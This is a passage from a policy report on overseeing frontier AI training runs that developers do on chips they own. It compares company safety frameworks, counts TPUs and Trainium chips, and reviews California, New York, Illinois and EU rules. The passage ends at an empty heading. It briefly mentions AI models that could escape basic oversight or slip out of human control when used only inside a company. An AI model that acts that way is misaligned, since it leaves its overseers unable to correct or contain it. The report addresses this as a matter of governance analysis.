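The laboratory would normally justify the reservation with results from smaller runs, which help predict how good the large model will be. At Meta, the reporting lines suggest that Zuckerberg settles the biggest disputes over capacity himself. The chief executives of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, or a few people close to them, probably do the same, but this is an inference from the sums involved. Most of the account of quotas and reservations is also inferred, from how shared clusters generally work, and may miss special arrangements for frontier models.

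### What the safety frameworks require

Sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A framework typically lists dangerous abilities an AI model might have, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily, but some laws now require them.

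The table compares Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (updated April 2026), Amazon's framework, published for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and xAI's framework (2026), which took effect on 30 June.

| | Safety approval before training | When testing happens | Use inside the company | Who signs off |
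|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | None | Before first outside release, with smaller checks after later training stages | High-risk uses only | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Microsoft | None | During and after pre-training, after post-training, before release, and at least every six months | No separate rules | Executive Officers or their delegates |
| Amazon | None | During training, before release and before major updates | Limits apply to public release | Senior leadership |
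| Meta | None, but a forecast of capabilities and compute | When abilities reach set levels, and usually near the end of training | Regular risk assessments | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI | No separate step, but development requires acceptable risk | At various stages of training, after certain events, and in full once a year | Possibly, as "use of the model" | Process includes legal and compliance reviews |

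Meta does the most before training. For each frontier model, it writes down the abilities it expects, the planned uses and the compute it expects to need. It then looks at similar models, its own or other companies', to predict which risks and tests will matter. Its framework doesn't require anyone to approve this forecast before training starts. xAI promises to proceed with "development" only if it judges the risks acceptable. Read literally, that includes starting a training run, but xAI judges the risks largely by testing the model, which it can't do before training it.

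The best argument for leaving approval until later is that nobody can measure what an untrained model will do, and a model that nobody has used or stolen can't do much harm. A company that finds a problem after training can still keep the model to itself. But by the time the test results arrive, the company has used computing power worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and it has a strong reason to find the risks acceptable. Before training starts, it could at least check whether the cluster is secure enough for the model it expects to produce, and whether its testers have the time and staff they need. Meta's forecast already contains much of the information such a check would use.

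**Stopping a run.** Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and release until it can. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, gave "Stop" as the measure for models at its highest risk level. The 2026 version replaces this with "Develop with Mitigations" and lets development continue if Meta keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable levels. Google DeepMind makes good security a condition of further development once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. However, it may count its security as adequate if it matches other companies' security for similar models, so weak security elsewhere could lower Google's standard. Amazon promises only to withhold the model from release.

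Microsoft has the most definite timetable for testing. It runs standard tests of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, during pre-training and at three later points. If a model does well enough, Microsoft then examines it more closely for specific dangers. Google DeepMind says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", but it commits to specific tests only at later stages. It conducts a full assessment before a new frontier model's first outside release, though it may skip this for small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It also runs a smaller check after each round of post-training, when developers refine the model. A large run at Google could therefore finish pre-training, usually its most expensive stage, before reaching a fixed test.

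Amazon says it tests during training but doesn't say how often. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite, one of the most capable reasoning models in Amazon's Nova 2.0 series, in the three risk areas of Amazon's framework: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Their report is evidence that Amazon applies the framework to particular models, but it covers a finished product and doesn't show who allowed the training to begin. xAI does a full assessment at least once a year. It may also run smaller tests when it updates a model, when a serious incident occurs, or when new uses of the model inside xAI's own systems materially increase the risk.

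Two of the frameworks use the amount of compute directly. Meta treats a model as frontier if its training, including later refinements, takes at least 10^26 operations. The example run would qualify about a third of the way through. Meta can also classify a model as frontier from the start if it expects the model to be more capable than existing ones in a dangerous area.

Microsoft mostly relies on legal definitions, but it has its own rule for refining an existing model, including another company's. It tests the refined model if the refinement used more than a third of the compute of the original training. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute another company's model originally took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The 100,000 chips in the example would pass that in about 23 hours, so the rule could apply to a job that is tiny by frontier standards.

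### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a new model for its own programming and research before any customer sees it. Google DeepMind's framework partly covers this use. If a model could dramatically speed up AI research or escape basic oversight, the company must review the risk before "high-risk internal deployments", such as automating AI research or building internal security systems. The review doesn't apply to further development of the model. Google DeepMind judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now to address misuse, such as an employee asking for help with a weapon.

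Meta regularly assesses whether internal use of its frontier models could lead to a catastrophe. It will send a summary to the relevant authorities "as appropriate", so Meta decides whether to send one unless a law requires it. Meta also points out that humans could lose control of a model used only by its own staff about as easily as one it had released. Amazon's framework is weakest on internal use, because its firm restrictions apply only when Amazon makes a model public. Microsoft's framework doesn't distinguish between internal and external deployment, so its rules may cover both, but it gives little guidance on models that only Microsoft engineers use.

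This coverage matters more for a company that supplies its own compute than for a developer that rents it. A cloud provider might notice that a customer had stopped training and started running a model. When Google or Meta does the same on its own chips, outsiders may not learn of the new model until it launches.

### Who signs, and what they sign

Nearly all the approvals in the frameworks concern a model's release. At Microsoft, the Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on whether to deploy a model after receiving the testers' results and a recommendation. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* likewise describes the company's central oversight process as "pre-release". Experts outside the development team decide when to bring in external testers, and Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversee the framework as a whole.

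At Amazon, a result above a danger threshold goes to the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model, the chief security officer and a lawyer. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go" decision. Telling the senior vice president makes sense, but that person also has the most to gain from a launch. Amazon's framework doesn't specify which leaders have the final vote or what happens if they disagree.

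Meta names two officers but is slightly inconsistent about their powers. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model, while in another, the director carries out the process and the Chief AI Officer must approve deployment. The second version would give the decision to an executive who, judging by the title, is also responsible for Meta's progress in AI.

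Google DeepMind doesn't name its decision-makers, so an investigator who wanted to know why Google had released a model would first have to find out who made the decision. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The second criticism applies to some degree to all five companies.

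Under these arrangements, decisions about compute and decisions about risk may be made almost separately until the end of training. At Meta, for example, the people who plan the compute report to Zuckerberg, while the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer. The director can ask for more tests or safeguards when the model is nearly ready, but the framework does not give the director a vote on whether the model gets its chips.

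### The compute limit in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft accepted a limit on its own training for a different, commercial reason. Its agreements with OpenAI restricted how it could pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work. The earlier contract barred Microsoft from building AGI on its own with OpenAI's research, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The Decoder describes the restriction more broadly, as a ban on developing AGI independently until 2030.

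In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the ban with a limit on size. OpenAI announced that Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared that AGI existed, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds". OpenAI described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, but gave no figure.

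It is not even clear whether the "size of systems" meant the number of chips in a cluster or the total FLOP in a run. A long run on a small cluster could stay within a limit on chips but exceed a limit on FLOP. If OpenAI meant total FLOP, the limit was probably well above 5 × 10^26, Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4. On the assumptions used earlier, Microsoft's MAI-1 would then have used less than a tenth of the permitted compute, and the example run would also have been allowed. The limit might have started to constrain Microsoft at Vineland, the site it is renting from Nebius. On the earlier estimate of the site's size, Microsoft could reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP there in about 54 days at 40% utilisation.

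It isn't clear whether the limit still exists. Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether anyone had achieved it, had not changed. In April they announced new terms, which make Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products non-exclusive and keep it in force until 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads those words as the end of the contract's AGI clause. If he is right, the limit, which applied until somebody declared AGI, no longer has an end point. The companies may have dropped it along with the clause, or it may now last as long as the licence.

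OpenAI competes with Microsoft, so it had a reason to enforce this limit. That matters to an outside overseer because a company training on its own computers normally has no second party with such a reason. But OpenAI would have needed to see how much compute Microsoft's own team was using, and renting data centres from Microsoft doesn't give it that information. It would also have had to show that the model used its intellectual property, since the October announcement tied the thresholds to that use. Proving where a training method came from is likely to be harder than counting chip-hours.

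### Records that an overseer could ask for

If the companies follow their own frameworks, some useful records should exist. Meta's forecast gives a model's expected compute and purpose. Microsoft's tests during and after pre-training should leave a rough record of when that stage took place. xAI says it documents the results of its risk assessments. To apply their thresholds, Meta also has to estimate the total operations used in training, and Microsoft has to know how much compute it used to refine a model. An official with the power to demand documents could reasonably ask both companies for these figures.

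Amazon's framework describes the most detailed technical records. When Amazon develops frontier models in accounts on its own cloud, it logs which machines exchange data and which internet addresses they look up. It also records everyone who enters its data centres and keeps those records for at least ten years. Amazon collects these records for security and none of them measure FLOP, but Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to have a recognisable pattern of network traffic. Amazon also separates the staff who run its buildings from those who have access to the software. Building staff could confirm that a hall full of chips was busy, but an inspector would have to ask the staff with software access what the chips were doing.

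Outsiders can only infer that a hyperscaler keeps the records that would establish the size of a training run. These include the request for a block of chips, the executive decision to grant it, the team's quota and the scheduler's log of each job. A company could hardly share a large cluster without such records. But a log might list a 90-day run as hundreds of separate jobs, because engineers restart the work after faults, and it might identify them by a project name that appears nowhere in the safety documents. An overseer would need the company to connect the log to those documents, so that it could match the model in a test report to the chip-hours used to train it.

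## Can oversight of chip sales see the accelerators a company designs for itself?

An official who can't get a company's training logs could try counting its chips instead. Sales records help with Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia knows roughly who ends up with them. They help much less with Google and Amazon, which design accelerators for their own data centres and until recently sold almost none. A Google chip in a Google building in Iowa needs no American export licence and may never appear in a sales record. Outsiders can estimate how many of these chips exist, but their estimates are too imprecise to reveal a cluster big enough for the example run.

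### Four families of in-house chips

| Chip | Recent generation | Main outside design partner | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Eighth generation, 2026 | Broadcom | Training and running Gemini and customers' models |
| Amazon Trainium | Trainium3, December 2025 | Marvell and Alchip | Training and running Claude and some Amazon models |
| Microsoft Maia | Maia 200, January 2026 | Marvell | Running finished models |
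| Meta MTIA | MTIA 300, 2026 | Broadcom | Choosing posts and advertisements |

TSMC, a Taiwanese *foundry* (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), manufactures the in-house chips of all four technology giants. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Broadcom and Marvell have about 95% of the business of helping companies design their own AI chips. Nearly all of the work on in-house chips therefore passes through TSMC, Broadcom and Marvell.

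TPUs and Trainium matter most here because developers train frontier models on them. Google added two TPU systems in November 2026, the TPU 8tx and the TPU 8i Max, making four in a year (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Microsoft presented Maia 200 as a chip for inference and trained MAI-1 on Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI reports that Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but mostly for its older kinds of AI. Epoch AI leaves both companies' chips out of its totals because it judges that Microsoft and Meta make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

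Price is a large part of the appeal of designing accelerators in-house. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for an Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, which has 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100. Trainium2 costs Amazon around $4,000 and has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed. Figures from Nvidia's chief executive imply an average price of $25,000 for the H100 and its close relative, the H200. Google and Amazon therefore pay roughly a quarter of Nvidia's price for the same peak speed, not counting servers and networks.

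### An Ironwood's journey

Google decides how its Ironwood TPU will work. Broadcom turns that design into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and sells the finished TPUs to Google, as Epoch AI explains. Google and Broadcom are both American companies, and they can do all this without telling the government how many chips they plan to make. Broadcom publishes its revenue from AI chips every quarter but doesn't break the figure down by customer.

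TSMC then makes the *logic dies*, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. It gets dozens of usable dies from each 12-inch wafer, and the most advanced wafers cost about $20,000 each. Outsiders can estimate the number of wafers from the revenue TSMC publishes for each generation of manufacturing technology, but this reveals little about AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced capacity for their accelerators in 2025, and Apple alone probably used more of the newest kind of wafer than all four. To find the TPUs, a government would need TSMC's records of customer orders.

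The next component, *high-bandwidth memory*, reveals more. Accelerators need this memory, which consists of stacks of chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. Few companies make it, and two of the largest suppliers are SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The same four designers took about 90% of the world's supply in 2025, so someone who knew which companies received the memory would know where most of the accelerators were coming from.

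TSMC joins the die and the memory in a process called CoWoS, about eight weeks before the finished chip ships. Nearly all high-end accelerators go through this step, and the four designers used about 87% of TSMC's capacity for it in 2025. CoWoS is therefore probably the best stage at which to count accelerators, whoever designed them and wherever they are going. But most of the work is done in Taiwan, so an American official would need help from TSMC or the Taiwanese government.

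Nvidia's accounts provide some evidence about chips at these middle stages. In January 2026 it reported $21.4 billion of inventory, split into raw materials, unfinished products and finished ones. When the government stopped it from selling its H20 chip to China, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. Epoch AI divided that sum by the cost of making an H20 and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matched independent reports. Nobody can do the same for TPUs, because outside partners handle the manufacturing and unshipped chips don't appear in Google's accounts.

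Finally, contractors build the chips into boards and racks, which go to a data centre. If the racks enter the United States from abroad, customs officers see a declaration. After that, the federal government has no regular source of information about them, because the duty to report large clusters ended when Biden's executive order was revoked.

### What an Nvidia sale leaves behind

Nvidia often sells its chips to server makers, which then sell them to the final owner. Nvidia still works out who that owner is from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. For example, it estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from its customers based in Taiwan came from chips going to owners in the United States and Europe. If the final owner is in a country where the export needs a licence, the seller has to name that owner in the application.

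Nobody needs an export licence when Nvidia sells chips to Meta for a data centre in Ohio, and the government learns no more about the sale than it does about Google's TPUs. The difference is that Nvidia has its own record of the order, so an official with the power to demand documents could compare what Meta says it bought with what Nvidia says it sold.

A registry of chip sales would make such comparisons routine, but whether it included Google's TPUs would depend on how its rules were written. Broadcom sells TPUs to Google, so a registry covering every transfer of a finished accelerator would include those purchases. If the registry covered only sales by a chip's designer to its customers, it would omit the TPUs that Google keeps.

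Sales oversight would be even harder to apply to Amazon, because it owns Annapurna Labs, which designs Trainium, and its outside partners play a smaller part than Broadcom does for Google. Amazon could argue that it was paying for manufacturing rather than buying accelerators. A registry that started with TSMC's factory output would avoid this argument, because TSMC has to deliver the chips to someone.

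Export licences depend on where the chips are going, so changing the definition of a sale would not help. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country. Even that rule, the broadest that officials seem to have considered, would not have covered chips that Google installed in the United States.

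### The checkpoints that remain

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule telling chip factories to look more closely at their customers, after a die that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo turned up in a Huawei accelerator in 2024. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the rule's main parts: licence requirements, reports to the government, a "Know Your Customer" vetting form, and lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies.

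The rule requires a foundry to presume that a chip made with advanced technology is a restricted AI accelerator unless there is a good reason not to. One such reason is that the designer is on the approved list. Another is that the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so a real accelerator fails that test, and whether the presumption holds depends on who designed it.

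Commerce put Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta on its first list of approved chip designers, along with Broadcom and Marvell. This was sensible for a rule against Chinese front companies, since Google is not suspected of working for Huawei. But the vetting and reporting now fall mainly on less familiar designers, and Google gets less scrutiny under the only American rule that applies where its TPUs are made.

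The diligence rule was still in effect in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, even though the Diffusion Rule, published a day before it, was no longer enforced. Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access also covers advanced chip design, so some details may have changed since. The diligence rule would be useful for counting TPUs only if Commerce required a report of the quantities that approved designers order, which TSMC already has on record.

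An importer has to tell customs who it is, what the goods are, what they are worth and where they came from. This requirement already applies to Google, so the government receives some information about imported TPU racks. But tariff categories are broad, and a rack of accelerators may fall into the same one as ordinary servers. The importer may also be the contractor that built the rack rather than Google. Customs officers would need the model and number of the chips to calculate their computing power.

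Outsiders see much less, because the government publishes import statistics by category and country, not by company. Commercial databases name importers, but they rely mostly on sea cargo records, and valuable electronics usually travel by air. TSMC has also begun making advanced wafers in Arizona. If packaging and assembly are also done in the United States, a TPU could be made and installed in a cluster without crossing a border.

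**Chip registries** remain proposals. In the most ambitious versions, every accelerator has a serial number, and its owner reports each transfer, loss or scrapping. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and check a sample of chips against the list. For Google's chips, the foundry or the packaging company would have to make the first entry, and later entries would be needed only when a chip moved or broke. Inspectors could use such a registry to establish that Google had 46,000 Ironwoods in one building, but not whether the chips had been used for the past three months to train a model or to answer questions.

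**Location checks** rely on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

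Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on advanced chips before export, but it had not become law by the end of that year. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed location software that its customers could choose to install. Both efforts target smuggling, such as moving a chip sold to Malaysia into China. They would reveal little about Google's chips, which everyone already assumes are in Google's data centres. Google would also control the keys and software used to locate its TPUs, unless the law required someone else to install them.

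### Counting chips that nobody sells in public

Epoch AI starts its estimate of TPUs with Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 financial year. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators, and the rest came from networking products. Google wasn't the only customer for custom accelerators, but Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that $13 billion to it. Financial analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion, and the growth in Google's spending on buildings and equipment suggests a similar figure.

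The next step is to divide this by the price of a TPU, which neither company publishes. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the logic die, memory, packaging and smaller parts, and estimates that an Ironwood costs between $4,600 and $5,500 to make. Broadcom keeps a gross margin of perhaps 50% to 65% of the selling price, so Google pays somewhere between $9,800 and $14,700.

The estimated number of chips depends as much on the mix of models as on the price. The older TPU v6e costs Google only about $4,100, so the same revenue could represent many v6e chips or far fewer Ironwoods. Epoch AI consulted experts about which model was in production each quarter, and concludes that Google received about 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025. For 2025 this implies an average price of $6,000, between the prices of the two models.

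The error ranges are wide. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI's central estimate is 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the typical range for its estimates at a factor of about 1.5 in either direction and describes the Trainium figures as the least certain.

Such estimates can be far off, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI used satellite images of Amazon's data centres for Anthropic, and company statements about them, to estimate that two sites held about a million of the chips at the end of 2025. It then had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips that was, and in January 2026 it published a total of 2.5 million. On 5 February Amazon told investors that just over 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI's estimate was 1.8 times that number, and it cut the estimate to match.

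One H100 does the work of about 1.5 Trainium2 chips, so the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips are equal to about 930,000 H100s. The example run takes 100,000 H100s 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, which 930,000 H100s would complete in just under ten days. The table repeats this calculation for two estimates of TPUs, the first from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and the second from Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

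| Chips | H100-equivalents | Days for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Trainium2, start of 2026 | 930,000, give or take 10% | 9 to 11 |
| Google's TPUs, end of 2025 | Almost 4 million (3.1 to 4.5 million) | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 | 2 million | 4.5 |

All three rows assume that every chip works on one job at 40% utilisation. No company could arrange this, so the figures in days only indicate scale and are not forecasts.

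The error range matters more for oversight than the central figure. The range for Google's TPUs is 1.4 million H100-equivalents wide, fourteen times the size of the example cluster. When Epoch AI revised its TPU model in January 2026, its estimate of computing power rose by 36%, mainly because Epoch had misjudged how quickly Google moved to newer chips. On the later total of almost 4 million H100-equivalents, that is a change of about a million, or ten example clusters.

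Google's spending is no better a guide. The example run needs about 43,000 Ironwoods, which would cost Google about $520 million, or less than 0.6% of the at least $91 billion it spent on buildings and equipment in 2025. At the rate Broadcom was shipping TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, it would deliver enough for the example cluster in less than five days. Estimates like these confirm that Google can train very large models, but they can't show whether it has set aside another cluster to do so.

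### When outsiders buy the chips

Google used to keep every TPU and rent some of them out. That began to change when Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of Ironwood TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of one gigawatt of chips for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 600,000 chips, or 10% to 20% of the year's expected production. Together they would have the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s and could complete the example run in a week.

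More buyers followed. In July 2026 Google's executives described the TPU as the start of a hardware business (Ghoshal, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, 2026). Google's chips have also gone into Meta's data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). According to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), in October OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first large cloud company apart from Google to offer them. Amazon is also making its custom chips more widely available (クラウド Watch, *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか*, 2026).

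These sales make TPUs more like Nvidia's chips for the purposes of oversight. Each sale has a contract and a named buyer, and a second company has a record of the order, so a sales registry could include it. A TPU sold abroad can also need an export licence, just as an Nvidia chip can. Buyers may disclose things that Google doesn't. For example, Anthropic reported in the filing for its share sale that its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serve customers and most of the rest to research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

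The same sales make it harder to count the chips that Google keeps. When Google was by far Broadcom's largest customer for custom accelerators, Broadcom's revenue was a fair guide to Google's purchases. By September 2026, Tan was reporting growing shipments of TPUs to Google, TPUs to Anthropic, and custom chips to OpenAI and Meta. He expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the next quarter, more than in all of the 2025 financial year (Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*). At that level, an error of ten percentage points in Google's share would change the estimate of its purchases by over $2 billion a quarter, before subtracting networking products.

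A sale can also remove a check on the buyer. When Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, Google can report on their use. If Anthropic buys the chips and runs them in its own data centre, it becomes its own supplier, as Google is. Broadcom knows how many chips it delivered and when, but nothing about the training runs that follow. If Oracle buys the TPUs and rents them out, Oracle replaces Google as the provider that can report on their use. An official would have to trace each batch of chips past its first buyer to find out whether anyone besides the developer could see how they were being used.

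## Which duties apply to a developer whoever supplies the compute?

Any company that trains a large enough model has duties under California law and the European Union's AI Act, whether it rents its chips or owns them. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted one. These *developer-side duties* apply to Google's and Meta's own laboratories, which the customer-verification rules leave out. But the American laws mostly require companies to publish safety documents around the time a model is released. Only the European rules give officials a way to learn that a very large training run is under way, or how much compute it used, and they cover only models that developers intend to offer in Europe.

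### What California requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 is much less demanding. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, compute providers and auditors, whereas SB 53 and New York's law apply only to developers.

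SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used to refine the same model later. It applies to anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Because the developer's intention counts, the duties apply before the example run passes the threshold on day 29.

Counting operations by model instead of by customer prevents a developer from getting under the threshold by splitting a training run among cloud companies. If a developer split the example run equally among four companies, each would see about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but SB 53 requires the developer to add up the parts. The same applies to Google when it trains a model in several of its own data centres.

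The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward this total, so Google couldn't escape these duties by moving Gemini into a small subsidiary. A large developer has to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. A company that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty.

A developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a transparency report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft modelled on them, lists what the report covers: the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments and any outside involvement. The list doesn't include the number of operations, the dates of training or the type of chip. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies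 to report all three for a foreign customer's training run, giving the federal government details about a Singaporean start-up's model that California doesn't now get about Gemini.

The developer must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Incidents include the theft of a model's parameters and harm from a loss of control, but training a very large model is not in itself an incident.

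In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design and disclose their own precautions while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. So far the law relies more on companies than on government checks, and it doesn't require the state to test models. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. Ziosi accepts that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

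California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. At the rate Google agreed to pay SpaceX, renting the chips for the example run would cost about 2,500 times that. A firm like Google probably worries less about the fine than about the embarrassment of a lawsuit and the internal documents it might reveal.

The law also gives employees a specific violation to report if a company ignores its published framework, so they would not just be revealing a trade secret. SB 53's special protections cover staff whose work concerns the most serious safety risks, but an engineer who assigns chips to jobs, and would know the size of a training run, may have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

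### New York and Illinois add ownership filings and audits

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and amendments have since brought it close to California's law. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

A large developer must also file current information about its ownership and business with the state. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, oversees these filings. Of these requirements, the ownership filing is the closest to customer verification, and it does not depend on a cloud provider because the developer identifies itself directly to the regulator. New York learns little from Google's filing, since Google's owners are public knowledge. A filing from a private company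 with foreign investors could be more useful, if the company complies.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also counts it among three enacted state laws. It largely follows New York's law, with the same 72-hour deadline and maximum penalty and a similar ownership filing. The main difference is that it also requires large developers to undergo an audit by an independent third party, a requirement that California and New York both dropped.

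The audit could help with self-supplied training because the auditor doesn't work for the developer, but how much it helps depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor checking whether Google followed its safety framework would read test results and records of decisions. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't require safety approval for a training run, so the auditor could find full compliance without asking how many chips the run used.

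Massachusetts may go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate has passed this requirement as part of an economic development bill, but the House version doesn't contain it. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the two chambers have been negotiating since 30 July. The bill will fail if they don't agree by 5 January 2027.

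### The European Union asks while training is still under way

The AI Act calls the developer of a model its "provider", which is easy to confuse with a compute provider. The Act's duties for model providers fall on companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they train them.

Every such company has to keep technical documentation that includes how much compute the training used and how long it took. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can ask for the documentation at any time. Developers rarely publish either figure.

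Stricter duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The second condition is there because, according to the Act's preamble, companies plan large runs and allocate the compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will reach the threshold. The Commission's guidelines therefore expect a developer to estimate the total compute before the main run begins.

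The example run passes 10^25 FLOP on its third day. If Google made its estimate on the day the run started, it would have to notify the Commission by day 14, with 76 days of training left. It could argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it would have to notify the Commission first.

The Commission can demand further information, test the model directly or through experts, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, the maximum is around $12 billion. But an official has to realize that something is missing before asking about it, so a developer that never sent a notice would be hard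 to catch.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each systemic-risk model, normally by the time they release it. They also promise to run simpler tests at chosen points during development, which can include when training compute reaches a set amount. The Act doesn't require third-party evaluation, as CSIS notes, but the code asks for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

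The table compares the four laws as they apply to a large developer.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Enacted in mid-2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 FLOP |
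| First notice of a particular model | Usually at release | Usually at release | Usually at release | Within two weeks of knowing that it will pass the threshold |
| Main filings | Framework, transparency report, incidents, summaries of internal-use risk | Framework, transparency report, incidents, ownership | As in New York, plus an audit | Notice, incidents, and technical documentation on request |
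| Outside check | None required | None required | Independent audit | Commission can demand information and test the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

### What Biden's executive order required

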